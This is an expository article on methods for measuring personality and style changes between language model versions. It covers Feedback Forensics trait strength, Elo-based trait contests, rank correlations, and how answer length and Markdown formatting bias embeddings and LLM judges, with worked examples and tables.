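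Discovered traits are hard to track across releases. Dunlap and colleagues warn that running VibeCheck again can produce different traits. When Findeis and colleagues used it to compare three newer models with GPT-4o, the three runs produced 21 traits under 19 different names. In another test, however, discovery suggested traits missing from their own preset list, including completeness and technical complexity. A researcher could use discovery once to extend a list, then keep the list fixed and test it on new prompts, because a trait chosen for separating two versions on one set of answers tends to separate them better on that set than on others.

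### How Feedback Forensics scores a trait

Feedback Forensics mostly uses a preset list of 40 traits. They cover format, tone, engagement and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily), safety, and reasoning. Typical entries are "is more verbose", "has a friendlier tone", "ends with a follow-up question" and "refuses to answer the question". In the 2026 revision, Findeis and colleagues compare ten models from the ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini families with GPT-4o as follows:

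1. Take 500 English prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers to their own questions. Put each prompt to every model, and pair the model's answer with GPT-4o's answer to the same prompt.
2. Show each pair to a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, together with a list of traits. For every trait, the judge names the answer that shows more of it, or replies "both" or "none". It may use "none" only when the trait doesn't apply.
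3. Count the pairs in which the judge chose one answer. Their share of all pairs is the trait's relevance.
4. Among those pairs, find how often the judge chose the tested model's answer. This share is the agreement.
5. Convert the agreement to a kappa, with the agreement expected by chance set at 0.5, and multiply it by the relevance.

The last step gives

kappa = (agreement − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 2 × agreement − 1

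strength = kappa × relevance

Suppose a researcher compares a new version with its predecessor on politeness. The judge picks one answer as more polite in 400 of the 500 pairs, and it picks the new version's answer in 300 of those. Relevance is 400 ÷ 500, or 0.8. Agreement is 300 ÷ 400, or 0.75, so kappa is 2 × 0.75 − 1, or 0.5. The strength is 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.4.

A quicker way to get the same number is to subtract losses from wins and divide by all pairs. The new version won 300 of the 500 pairs and lost 100, so the trait's strength is (300 − 100) ÷ 500 = 0.4. VibeCheck calculates its separability score the same way. Strength runs from −1 to 1, and a negative value means the new version shows less of the trait.

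Chance agreement has to be fixed at 0.5 here because the usual kappa estimates it from how often each party picks the first or second answer in the stored data. If the file always lists the new version second, the label "new version" always refers to the second answer. The judge picks that answer 75% of the time, so the estimated chance agreement is 75%, the same as the observed agreement, and kappa is 0. Findeis and colleagues confirmed that the usual kappa fails in this way for all 400 combinations of model and trait. The judge sees the answers in random order, so 0.5 is the right figure for chance.

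Strength also has a simpler baseline than an average embedding distance. If two answers come from the same version, each is equally likely to be the more polite, so the expected strength is zero, even with only one answer per prompt. The strength measured in any particular sample will still differ slightly from zero, and Findeis and colleagues estimate this error by resampling the pairs. For most traits in the comparison of model families, the 95% interval extends 0.02 to 0.08 on either side of the reported strength.

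### Consistency and size

Like a classifier's accuracy, strength measures consistency. The size of the difference matters only because a larger one makes the judge's choice more reliable. If every answer from the new version is slightly more polite than the old version's, perhaps by one added "please", and the judge notices each time, the strength is 1. It would also be 1 if the old version were rude in every answer and the new one courteous.

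Different patterns can also produce the same strength, as these invented results for 500 pairs show.

| Pairs where the trait is relevant | New version shows more | Old version shows more | Kappa | Relevance | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 300 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 350 | 150 | 0.4 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 500 | 250 | 250 | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
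| 10 | 0 | 10 | −1.0 | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The third row could describe a version that is always more polite to people who ask for advice and otherwise unchanged. The first two rows describe a less consistent tendency across most prompts. The last row describes the version that stopped sympathizing with upset users. Its kappa is −1, the lowest possible, but its strength is almost the same as for no change.

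Findeis and colleagues multiply kappa by relevance because kappa alone gives too much prominence to rare traits. When they used the same method to find which traits people prefer, "is more offensive" had the highest kappa of any trait, 0.74, but it applied to only 70 of 10,000 pairs, so its strength was 0.005. This weighting suits a summary of typical behaviour, but for a rare, serious change, a researcher should read kappa and relevance separately.

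Absolute ratings could help measure the size of a difference, since an extra "please" and a switch from rude to courteous should produce different gaps in the average rating. For some traits, a count is better. If a judge picks the new version as more verbose in every pair, comparing the two versions' average word counts will show whether the new one is 5% or 300% longer.

### Changes within three model families

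Findeis and colleagues measured how much each model family changed by taking the gap between the highest and lowest strength of each trait across the family's versions, then averaging the gaps over all 40 traits. This mean maximum difference was 0.26 for ChatGPT and 0.13 for both Claude and Gemini. The ChatGPT figure covers GPT-5-Chat, GPT-5.1-Chat and GPT-5.3-Chat, which were released closer together than the versions in either other family.

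The table shows some of the strengths behind the ChatGPT figure, all relative to GPT-4o.

| Trait | GPT-5-Chat | GPT-5.1-Chat | GPT-5.3-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses more bold and italics | 0.69 | −0.50 | −0.43 |
| Is more verbose | 0.23 | −0.85 | −0.58 |
| Has more structured formatting | 0.42 | −0.63 | −0.47 |
| Is more concise | −0.17 | 0.79 | 0.49 |
| Has a friendlier tone | 0.26 | −0.18 | 0.14 |
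| Ends with a follow-up question | 0.46 | 0.07 | 0.16 |
| Includes more ethical considerations | −0.02 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

GPT-5.1-Chat's answers were shorter, plainer and less friendly than those of its predecessor, GPT-4o. GPT-5.3-Chat kept most of the plainness but became friendlier again.

ChatGPT's average of 0.26 weights all 40 traits equally, but some of them overlap. Bold type, structured formatting, verbosity and conciseness are only four of the 40, yet they contribute about two fifths of the ChatGPT total. Leaving them out lowers the averages to about 0.17 for ChatGPT, 0.10 for Claude and 0.12 for Gemini. ChatGPT still changed most, but by a smaller margin. Adding traits such as "uses more headings" and "writes longer paragraphs" would widen the margin again, even with the same models.

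Claude and Gemini have the same average, but different traits account for it. The Claude line changed most in bold type, which rose from −0.42 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 0.34 for Claude Opus 4.7, and in structured formatting. The Gemini line changed most in politeness, friendliness and compliments. Gemini 2.5 Pro praised the user's question far more than GPT-4o did (0.55), but Gemini 3 Pro did not (−0.03). Many users would probably see the loss of compliments as a bigger change of character than the extra bold type. Part of the Claude change may be a difference between product lines, because Opus 4.7 is not the direct successor of the earlier Sonnet models.

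Using GPT-4o as the reference puts all ten models on one scale, but it can hide differences between them. If one version's answers are always 10 words shorter than GPT-4o's and another's are always 200 words shorter, both could score −1 for verbosity.

A fixed judge is another source of error because it may favor models from its own family. Findeis and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to judge other Gemini models. When they tested for this preference, they found some effect on individual traits, but not enough to change the main results.

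### Two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Findeis and colleagues also made one comparison without a third model as reference. Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version with almost the same name was competing on Chatbot Arena, and some users noticed that the two behaved differently. Outsiders could no longer query the experimental version, but Chatbot Arena had published a set of its answers. The researchers gave the public version the same prompts and had the judge compare the two sets of answers.

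| Trait | Strength, Arena version relative to public version |
|---|---|
| Is more verbose | 0.97 |
| Uses more bold and italics | 0.96 |
| Uses a more enthusiastic tone | 0.95 |
| Compliments the user's question | 0.92 |
| Is more empathetic to the user | 0.84 |
| Uses more formal language | −0.37 |
| Is more concise | −0.75 |

A strength of 0.97 means that the Arena version gave the more verbose answer in at least 97% of the pairs. It was also more enthusiastic almost as consistently. These results support the users' impression that the two versions differed, and they show which traits changed. But many values are close to the maximum, so they can't show which trait changed most.

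Verbosity and conciseness are opposites, but their strengths aren't equal and opposite, possibly because the judge applies the two descriptions differently. On 10,000 other pairs from Chatbot Arena, the same judge marked "more verbose" as relevant in 96% and "more concise" in only 47%, perhaps because it tended not to call either of two long answers concise. Rewording a trait between studies can therefore change its strength even if the models' answers stay the same.

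### How often people agree with the judge

Feedback Forensics compared its judge with two of its authors, who labelled 101 pairs of answers on ten traits without seeing the judge's decisions. For each trait, they decided whether it was relevant and, if so, which answer showed more of it. The researchers then merged the two sets of labels, marking a trait "not relevant" if both people found it relevant but chose different answers.

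Gemini 2.5 Flash was tested as a judge in two ways. The single-vote judge, used for most of the experiments, labels each pair once. The multi-vote judge labels each pair several times and marks the trait as not relevant unless all the votes agree. The table averages the results over the ten traits.

| Comparison | Agreement on relevance | Agreement on the choice of answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single-vote judge and people | 0.80 | 0.88 |
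| Multi-vote judge and people | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| One person and the other | 0.82 | 0.88 |

The agreement on choices is encouraging, since guessing would give 0.5. The single-vote judge agreed with the two people as often as they agreed with each other. But the figures in the right-hand column cover only pairs that both sides marked as relevant. The merged labels leave out pairs on which the two people chose different answers, and the multi-vote judge also leaves out pairs on which its own votes differed. Some of the rise from 0.88 to 0.95 probably comes from dropping hard cases. The multi-vote judge costs three times as much, so Findeis and colleagues used single votes.

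Agreement with people varies widely by trait. The single-vote judge matched people's choices 95% of the time on verbosity but only 64% on factual correctness. Some traits had three or fewer pairs, too few to support conclusions about them.

People had more trouble deciding whether a trait applied at all than choosing an answer. Their raw agreement on whether a trait applied was 82%, but most of it could have arisen by chance. On politeness, for example, they agreed 78% of the time, but random labelling would have produced about 76% agreement given how often each of them marked the trait as relevant, so kappa was only 0.09. The average kappa was 0.34 for relevance and 0.60 for the choice of answer, although the second average leaves out four traits for which kappa was undefined.

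*MindTailor* (2026), which compares systems for emotional support, reports a similar pattern among judges. Pairs of its three judges agreed on 66% to 76% of verdicts when ties were allowed. Among comparisons where neither judge called a tie, they agreed on 82% to 91%.

The effect on strength depends on which pairs the judges disagree about. In the politeness example, the new version won 300 pairs and lost 100. Suppose a stricter judge marked 100 of these 400 pairs as irrelevant. If the new version had won 50 of those and lost 50, it would now lead by 250 to 50, and the strength would still be 0.4. If it had won all 100, the lead would fall to 200 to 100 and the strength to 0.2. Disputed pairs are probably split more evenly than the rest, because weak evidence for a trait usually makes it harder to tell which answer has more of it. But a small, consistent change in tone could produce many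 pairs that one judge marks as irrelevant and another awards to the new version.

The human check also left out some of the traits that matter most for persona. It covered the ten traits that people's preferences on Chatbot Arena most favoured or disfavoured, which included politeness but not friendliness, empathy, enthusiasm or humour. The high strengths for enthusiasm and empathy in the Maverick comparison therefore come from a judge that nobody had checked on those two traits. Both labellers had also helped to design the method, and other people may have a different idea of what counts as polite. A researcher who wants to claim that a new version is colder could have several outsiders label a hundred or so pairs for warmth, using prompts where warmth is likely to matter.

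## What do contests between traits show about a new version?

VibeCheck and Feedback Forensics compare answers from two models and record which shows more of a trait. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead make traits compete within a single model. To check whether their training had changed a model's character, they offered the model a choice between two traits and looked at how it then wrote. They didn't ask the model to describe itself, because such self-reports match people's impressions only weakly.

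### How a contest works

1. Pick two traits at random from a list of 144 single words, such as "gentle", "concise", "poetic" and "patient".
2. In a system prompt, tell the model to answer in the manner of one of them, without revealing which it has chosen.
3. Send it a user's message. Maiya and colleagues took theirs from WildChat, a collection of messages that people have sent to chatbots.
4. Show the reply to a judge, which decides which of the two traits the model adopted. That trait wins.
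5. Repeat this thousands of times and turn the wins and losses into a rating for each trait.

Lambert, a co-author, in *Opening the black box of character training* (2025), compares the process to a tournament. The ratings use the Elo system, designed for chess players. If traits A and B have ratings R(A) and R(B), the expected score of A, which is its predicted chance of winning, is

E(A) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A)) ÷ 400))

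After the contest, the new rating is

R′(A) = R(A) + K × (S(A) − E(A))

S(A) is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and K sets how far one result can move a rating.

Suppose a model's rating for "gentle" is 1100 and its rating for "concise" is 1000. The expected score of "gentle" is 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.25)), or about 0.64. The model answers the driving-test question with three bullet points, and the judge decides that it chose "concise". If K is 32, "gentle" loses 32 × 0.64, or about 20 points, and "concise" gains the same amount. If "gentle" had won, as expected, it would have gained only about 12 points.

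When one trait gains rating points, another loses the same number, so the average rating never changes. A trait can therefore fall in the ranking just because the model now picks other traits more often.

The order of the contests also matters, because each update starts from the current ratings. *Elo Uncovered* (Boubdir, Kim and colleagues, 2023) simulated 1,000 matches between two competitors and shuffled the results. When one competitor won at least 60% of the time, the ratings were stable. When the two were almost equal, a single ordering could put the weaker one ahead, and the ratings became stable only when averaged over about 100 orderings. *SciArena* (2025) avoids this problem by using a Bradley–Terry model, which fits all the ratings to all the results at once. A researcher comparing two versions should also use such a model, because the contests have no natural order.

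### A check against known changes

Maiya and colleagues trained three small open models to adopt particular personas, so they knew what results to expect from the contests. They ran 25,000 contests for each measurement. Training a model to be loving raised its ratings for gentle traits and lowered them for arrogant ones, even though the training text described only the desired behaviour. The average Spearman correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before this training to 0.87 after it.

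This is good evidence that the contests respond to a real change of character, at least a large one. The evidence would be stronger with a different judge, because GLM 4.5 Air also wrote the example answers used to train the personas and may have been unusually good at recognising them. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge a risk of circularity and recommend checks by people and other judges.

### Nine developers' models

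In *Same Voice, Different Lab*, Krishna, Chadalavada and Jo (2026) applied the method to nine models from different developers, and to GPT-4o. They used the same 144 traits and ran 10,256 trials per model, or about one for each of the 10,296 possible pairs and 142 per trait. GLM 4.5 Air was again the judge. They chose it as a relatively unbiased base model (one without further training as an assistant), although they note that true base models are hard to find.

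The nine models' trait rankings were fairly similar. Correlations between pairs of models averaged 0.763, ranging from 0.636 for Qwen3 and Trinity-Mini to 0.906 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.1. All the models favoured traits such as "systematic" and "methodical". They disagreed most about traits in the middle of the ranking.

| Average rank of trait | Typical standard deviation of its rank across models |
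|---|---|
| 1 to 20 | 9.2 |
| 21 to 50 | 18.5 |
| 51 to 100 | 22.5 |
| Below 100 | 15.7 |

The middle 50 traits account for roughly half of the sum of the squares of these deviations across all traits, and the top 20 account for about 4%. The middle group includes "poetic", "contemplative" and "playful", and Krishna and colleagues conclude that models develop distinct personalities in this group.

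Some of the pattern would appear anyway, because a trait can have an average rank near the top only if almost every model puts it there, while a trait that some models rank 5th and others 140th ends up in the middle. Ratings are also closer together in the middle, so the same error changes a trait's rank more there. With 142 contests, chance can easily shift a trait's win rate by four percentage points, or about 30 Elo points. If we assume the ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 150, a 30-point error moves a trait about 11 places in the middle of the ranking, but fewer than two places when its rating is 300 points above average. But the ranks of "poetic" had a standard deviation of 36.8 across models, which is too much for this kind of error to explain.

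### From GPT-4o to GPT-5.1

The trait rankings of GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 had a correlation of 0.831, which Krishna and colleagues call strong, but some traits moved many places. The last column below shows how much each trait's change in rank lowers the correlation.

| Trait | Rank in GPT-4o | Rank in GPT-5.1 | Places moved | Effect on correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poetic | 29 | 124 | −95 | −0.018 |
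| Patient | 79 | 17 | +62 | −0.008 |
| Mystical | 111 | 136 | −25 | −0.001 |
| Structured | 9 | 1 | +8 | −0.0001 |

"Conservative" also rose 61 places, while "idealistic" fell 62, "nostalgic" 52 and "enthusiastic" 47.

The effects are small because of how the correlation is calculated. With n traits and no ties, the Spearman correlation is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σd² ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the number of places that a trait moved. For 144 traits, the formula becomes 1 − Σd² ÷ 497,640. The fall of "poetic" contributes 95², or 9,025, to the sum and so lowers the correlation by only 0.018. If the six traits that moved by 47 places or more in these results had been the only ones to move, the correlation would still have been about 0.95. Someone who used the old version for its lyrical, enthusiastic replies could lose most of what they liked about it while the overall figure hardly moved.

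The formula also gives every trait equal weight. A change in how a model ranks "systematic" against "methodical" counts as much as an equal change in "warm" or "playful", though few users would notice the first. Almost all assistants also agree on many traits, such as strongly preferring "structured" to "foolish". This agreement keeps the correlation high, so two versions can score as similar and still feel very different to talk to.

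The correlation of 0.831 between GPT-5.1 and its predecessor isn't especially high for this list. It implies that the sum of squared rank differences (Σd²) is about 84,000, so the root-mean-square move was 24 places out of 144. It is also lower than the 0.906 between GPT-5.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5, so by this measure GPT-5.1 was closer to a competitor's model than to its own predecessor.

There is no second run of GPT-4o to show how much the ranking changes by chance. Under the same assumptions about error and spread as before, the rankings from two runs of an unchanged model would correlate at about 0.96, or lower if the order of the contests added noise. Chance therefore probably explains some, but not most, of the gap between 0.831 and 1. It might explain a good part of an eight-place move in the middle of the ranking, but it is very unlikely to explain a fall of 95 places.

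Krishna and colleagues think the two models probably share a base model, in which case the differences would come from later training. They also say the shifts mirror OpenAI's finding that sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. But that figure comes from the announcement of GPT-5, which came before GPT-5.1, so it only loosely supports their results.

### Choosing a trait and having one

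A contest measures which trait a model adopts when told to adopt one, an instruction users rarely give. "Poetic" ranked 29th for GPT-4o, which means it won fairly often against other traits, not that GPT-4o would answer the driving-test question in verse. The result supports the claim that GPT-5.1 is less inclined to adopt a poetic manner when offered one, but we would need other evidence to claim that its everyday replies have become less poetic.

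Two results suggest that the traits a model favours in these contests can differ from those it shows in ordinary replies. When Gemma 3 4B was instructed to choose the trait it would most like to adopt, before any character training, its highest-rated trait was "anxious". People who use Gemma probably wouldn't describe its ordinary replies that way. "Structured" rose to first place in GPT-5.1, yet when Findeis and colleagues compared ordinary answers, GPT-5.1-Chat used much less structured formatting than GPT-4o. These results don't directly contradict each other, because a reply can be well organised without headings or bullets, and the two studies may have used different variants of GPT-5.1. But reading the ranking as a description of layout would give the wrong direction of change.

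Trait names may also influence the choice. All nine models put "sycophantic" among their bottom 15 traits, but a model that flatters its users may still avoid a word that is plainly an insult. *Mind the Gap* (2026) describes a less direct test, in which a model chooses an action in a dilemma instead of picking a value by name, and the values that support the action win. A trait contest is somewhere between this test and a questionnaire, because the model sees the trait names but has to act on its choice.

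The model may also ignore the instruction. If it writes its usual tidy reply when the options are "structured" and "mystical", the judge will probably pick "structured", and the contest will count a habit as a choice. Maiya and colleagues ran one set of contests in which they told the model to choose at random. If it did, every trait would have a rating near 1000, so any large, repeatable spread in those contests has some other cause. Another useful control would be to send the same messages without the instruction and have the judge name the trait each reply shows more of. If "poetic" fell just as far in that ranking, the claim about everyday replies would be much stronger.

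### Which option comes first

The prompt lists the traits as "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", and models can be sensitive to this order. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, showing every pair in both orders. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B, nearly half of the decisive pairs flipped when the options swapped places. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, made 20 models carry out the task they picked and still found large position biases in several. They estimated the bias as an extra term in a Bradley–Terry model so that it didn't distort the ratings.

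If the order is random, a position bias doesn't favour any particular trait, but it makes the results noisier and pulls all the ratings towards 1000. This could affect how Krishna and colleagues interpret the spread of ratings. They found that creative traits had higher ratings in models whose ratings were tightly bunched, and took this as a sign of a more neutral identity. GPT-5.1 had widely spread ratings and the lowest average for creative traits, 757, so a typical creative trait would beat an average trait only about 20% of the time. But a model that often chose by position, or ignored the instruction, would also have bunched ratings, and its creative traits would be near 1000 for that reason alone. An update that only made a model better at following instructions could therefore look like a loss of creativity. Ranks are safer to compare than ratings, because pulling all the ratings towards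 the middle by the same proportion doesn't change their order.

### What one reply and one judge leave out

Each trial records a single reply, so the results apply to the start of a conversation. Maiya and colleagues show that models can behave differently in later replies. In one test, an untrained model wrote the first reply and a trained one answered "Tell me more". Models that had completed only the first stage of character training returned to the ordinary assistant's manner more often than fully trained ones. A new version might begin as warmly as the old one and turn impersonal by the third reply, and these contests would not show the change.

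With only one judge, a change in rank can also reflect how that judge interprets a word. The list doesn't define its words, which include "organic", "universal" and "cool". "Conservative" could describe cautious advice or a political outlook, so its rise of 61 places is hard to interpret without reading the replies. Using the same judge for both versions doesn't solve this. If the judge treats every long, careful explanation as "patient", a version that only became more thorough will seem more patient.

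Krishna and colleagues also saved money by testing smaller or earlier models from some developers, such as Claude Haiku 4.5 in place of Claude Opus 4.5. They argue that models in a family have similar capabilities and error rates, but such models could still differ in character. The correlation of 0.906 is therefore weak evidence about how closely the two companies' largest models resemble each other. The substitutions matter less for the comparison of GPT-4o with GPT-5.1, since the study tested both. However, GPT-5 came out between them, and Findeis and colleagues found that friendliness rose in GPT-5-Chat and fell in GPT-5.1-Chat. "Poetic" may have fallen in either release, or dropped in GPT-5 and partly recovered in GPT-5.1.

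## How do length and formatting distort the scores?

The older version's driving-test reply is a 52-word paragraph, and the newer version's is three bullet points totaling 16 words. These differences in length and formatting can change a persona distance even when the tone stays the same, in ways that depend on the kind of measure.

### Long answers in an embedding

An encoder first computes an embedding for every token in a text and then has to combine them into one, a step called pooling. In mean pooling, it takes their average:

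embedding = (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ) ÷ n

When an answer's embedding is the average of its token embeddings, a sympathetic opening of 10 tokens supplies a fifth of the average in a 50-token answer but only a fiftieth in a 500-token answer. The opening's actual influence won't match these fractions exactly, because each token's embedding also depends on the tokens around it. Still, if a new model version kept the sympathetic opening and added a page of detail, its embeddings could shift as if it had become less sympathetic.

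Averaging token embeddings also discards how much they vary, so two different texts can end up with nearly the same embedding. *Why Mean Pooling Works* (2026) measures how often this collapse happens. Encoders trained with contrastive learning tended to show less collapse than the language models they were built on. For one encoder, the average collapse score on pairs of Wikipedia texts fell modestly, from 0.139 before contrastive training to 0.122 after it.

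Every encoder has a maximum input length, and some software cuts off any text beyond it. This would remove closing questions from long answers but not short ones, so if a new version's answers were only longer, it would seem that they no longer end with questions. Researchers should count how many answers exceed the limit before computing distances.

Long texts can be harder to tell apart even when they fit within the embedding model's input limit. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) describes earlier work on "length-induced embedding collapse", in which the embeddings of longer texts vary less. If this happened to a version whose answers had doubled in length, its within-version distance would fall, making it look more consistent than it was. But the paper disputes that length is the cause. Its experiments suggest that embeddings bunch together mainly when the meaning shifts within a text.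 If so, the embeddings of long answers about one driving fault would bunch together less than those of equally long answers that also covered nerves, insurance and the cost of lessons.

Qiu and colleagues found that embedding scores correlate only weakly with similarity in form, so length probably has a small effect on the scores of most chat replies. A researcher can check this by comparing within-version distances for short answers with those for long answers.

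### Vocabulary counts

Some stylometric features depend on text length because of how they are calculated. The type-token ratio, a common measure of vocabulary variety, divides the number of different words in a text by the total number of words. It tends to fall as a text grows, because common words such as "the" and "a" keep recurring while new words appear less often.

| Text | Words | Different words | Type-token ratio |
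|---|---|---|---|
| Newer reply | 16 | 14 | 0.88 |
| Older reply, whole | 52 | 45 | 0.87 |
| Older reply, first 16 words | 16 | 15 | 0.94 |

Comparing the whole replies makes the newer version's vocabulary look slightly more varied, but at equal length the older version's is more varied. Repeating the older reply in full would halve its ratio of distinct words to total words, to 0.43, without changing its style.

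The measure of textual lexical diversity, or MTLD, asks instead how many words a text runs on average before its vocabulary becomes repetitive. A program reads the text from the start and updates the type-token ratio after each word. When the ratio drops below a threshold, usually 0.72, the program counts one "factor" and starts again from the next word. Words left over at the end count as part of a factor:

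partial factor = (1 − final ratio) ÷ (1 − 0.72)

MTLD is the number of words divided by the number of factors, averaged over a forward and a backward reading. A 600-word text with 8 factors scores 75, and so does a 1,200-word text with 16. A longer text has more factors as well as more words, so the score doesn't fall just because a text is longer.

MTLD still needs a reasonable amount of text. Neither driving-test reply completes a factor, so both scores, about 108 for the older reply and 36 for the newer, come only from a partial factor. If the newer reply repeated one word instead of two, its score would double to 72. MTLD is more useful on answers of a few hundred words, or on many short answers joined together, although a stock closing line repeated in every answer would then lower the score.

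A rate per word can fall when replies get longer, even if the habit it measures hasn't changed. The older reply asks one question in 52 words, or 19 per 1,000. If a new version also ended with one question but wrote 200 words first, its rate would be about 5 per 1,000, which could be mistaken for a loss of interest in the user. For habits that occur once per reply, such as a greeting or a closing question, the share of replies that contain them is a better measure.

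### Judges and padded answers

Verbosity bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers regardless of quality. Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023, along with judges' preferences for answers in a certain position and for their own outputs. *Style Over Substance* (2025, first version 2023) reports that answers with factual errors received higher ratings than answers that were too short.

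People often choose longer answers too. Findeis and colleagues analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each chose the better answer in the same 10,000 pairs. The table gives the strength of each trait, which here measures how consistently annotators chose the answer with more of that trait. There are two sets of choices from the experts and two from the non-experts.

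| Trait of the chosen answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30 and 0.32 | 0.37 and 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22 and 0.23 | 0.25 and 0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.16 and 0.15 | 0.16 and 0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo, now an old judge model, favoured verbose answers about as strongly as non-experts did. Findeis and colleagues suggest that experts rely less on simple rules of thumb. These figures are correlations, so they can't show how much of the preference is bias. A longer answer may win because it contains more useful information.

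A better test is to add words without adding information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), Soumik gave five judges 50 pairs of answers in which one was an expanded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long. An unbiased judge should call these pairs ties. Each judge's score was the share of pairs in which it chose the longer answer minus the share in which it chose the shorter. The scores were 0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. With only 50 pairs, chance can easily move a score by 0.1, so Claude's score is weak evidence that it favors shorter answers. When the shorter answer was truncated, all five judges chose the complete answer at least 88% of the time.

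In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) tested newer judges on 500 mathematics and science questions. Each question had two answers with the right result, one clearer than the other. GPT-4 Turbo padded one of the two with redundant sentences. The table shows how many more verdicts per 100 changed after padding than when the researchers resubmitted the original pair.

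| Judge | Better answer padded | Worse answer padded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7 | 16 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 19 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 14 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 13 | 1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 17 | 1 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo chose an answer more often after it was padded. The five judges from 2026 chose it less often, even though they were instructed to ignore length. These newer judges look almost unbiased on older tests, which padded only the worse answer, because penalizing an answer for length doesn't change the verdict when the judge already prefers the other one. Padding the better answer shows that length still affects their verdicts.

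Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found almost no effect of length. For each of 21 judges, the correlation between the verdicts and the difference in length between the two answers was below 0.011. They caution that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of bias. They also used ordinary answers, in which extra length may be padding, information or both. If a judge rewarded the information and marked down the padding, the correlation could be near zero even though length affected many individual verdicts.

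Formatting may matter more than length. Soumik also gave the judges pairs of texts with the same content, one in plain prose and one in Markdown, the symbols that produce headings, lists and bold type. The score for preferring Markdown was between 0.40 and 0.76 for four judges and 0.10 for GPT-4o. On 30 of these pairs, two people chose the Markdown version 57% of the time on average, while the same four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. This check was small, but the gap is wide for some judges.

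All these judges were choosing the better answer, and a judge asked for the warmer answer may treat padding differently. Lukassen and colleagues' padding includes phrases such as "interestingly enough" and "quite simply", which a judge of quality may count as clutter and a judge of warmth as friendly chat. A researcher can test this by padding some of the old version's answers and asking the judge whether the original or the padded copy is warmer.

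### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which a judge compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline model. The model's score is its win rate. In 2024 both the judge and the baseline were versions of GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* that length could easily change the score. The baseline model won 22.9% of comparisons with its own standard answers when they asked it to be concise, and 64.3% when they asked it for as much detail as possible.

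Their correction is a logistic regression, which predicts the probability of a win from a sum of terms:

P(model wins) = logistic(model term + length term + instruction term)

where logistic(z) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−z)).

- The model term is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline.
- The length term is φ × tanh(d), where d is the model's answer length minus the baseline's, divided by the standard deviation of that difference. The coefficient φ shows how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The function tanh levels off at 1 and −1, so the difference between long and very long answers has little effect.
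- The instruction term allows for the fact that some instructions are harder for the baseline, and that models differ in how much this helps them.

After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues estimate what the win rate would have been if both answers had been the same length. They set d to 0, which removes the length term because tanh(0) is 0. They compute the win probability from the remaining terms for each instruction and average the results.

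Suppose the model term is 0.2, φ is 1, the instruction term is 0 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The length term is then tanh(1), or 0.76, and the predicted chance of winning is logistic(0.2 + 0.76), or 72%. At equal length, the chance is logistic(0.2), or 55%.

With this correction, the baseline's win rate ranged only from 41.9% when concise to 51.6% when detailed. The Spearman correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of 38 models and Chatbot Arena's ranking by human votes rose from 0.94 to 0.98. This suggests that the uncorrected judge rewarded length more than people did, although the evidence for an improvement is inconclusive (p = 0.07). The correction also doesn't remove every effect of length. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing the requested length still moved one model's corrected win rate between 23% and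 29%.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

The votes on Chatbot Arena come from people, but length and formatting affect those too. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added style to the Bradley–Terry model behind the ranking. The post first appeared as LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). If β is a model's strength, the regression is

P(A wins) = logistic(β(A) − β(B) + γ₁Z₁ + γ₂Z₂ + γ₃Z₃ + γ₄Z₄)

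The four Z values describe differences in length, headings, bold type and lists, and each γ shows how much that difference affects the votes. For length, the starting point is

(length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

Style control measures the difference in length between two answers as a fraction of their combined length. This is 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, though the gap is 20 tokens in both cases. Fitting the style effects and model strengths together gives each model a coefficient β, which describes its strength when the two answers have the same style. AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate length effect for each model, while style control estimates one for all models.

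Length had by far the largest effect of the four. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose. Li and colleagues warn that their analysis is observational. For example, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better, and the regression may then attribute a win to length when it was due to the reasoning.

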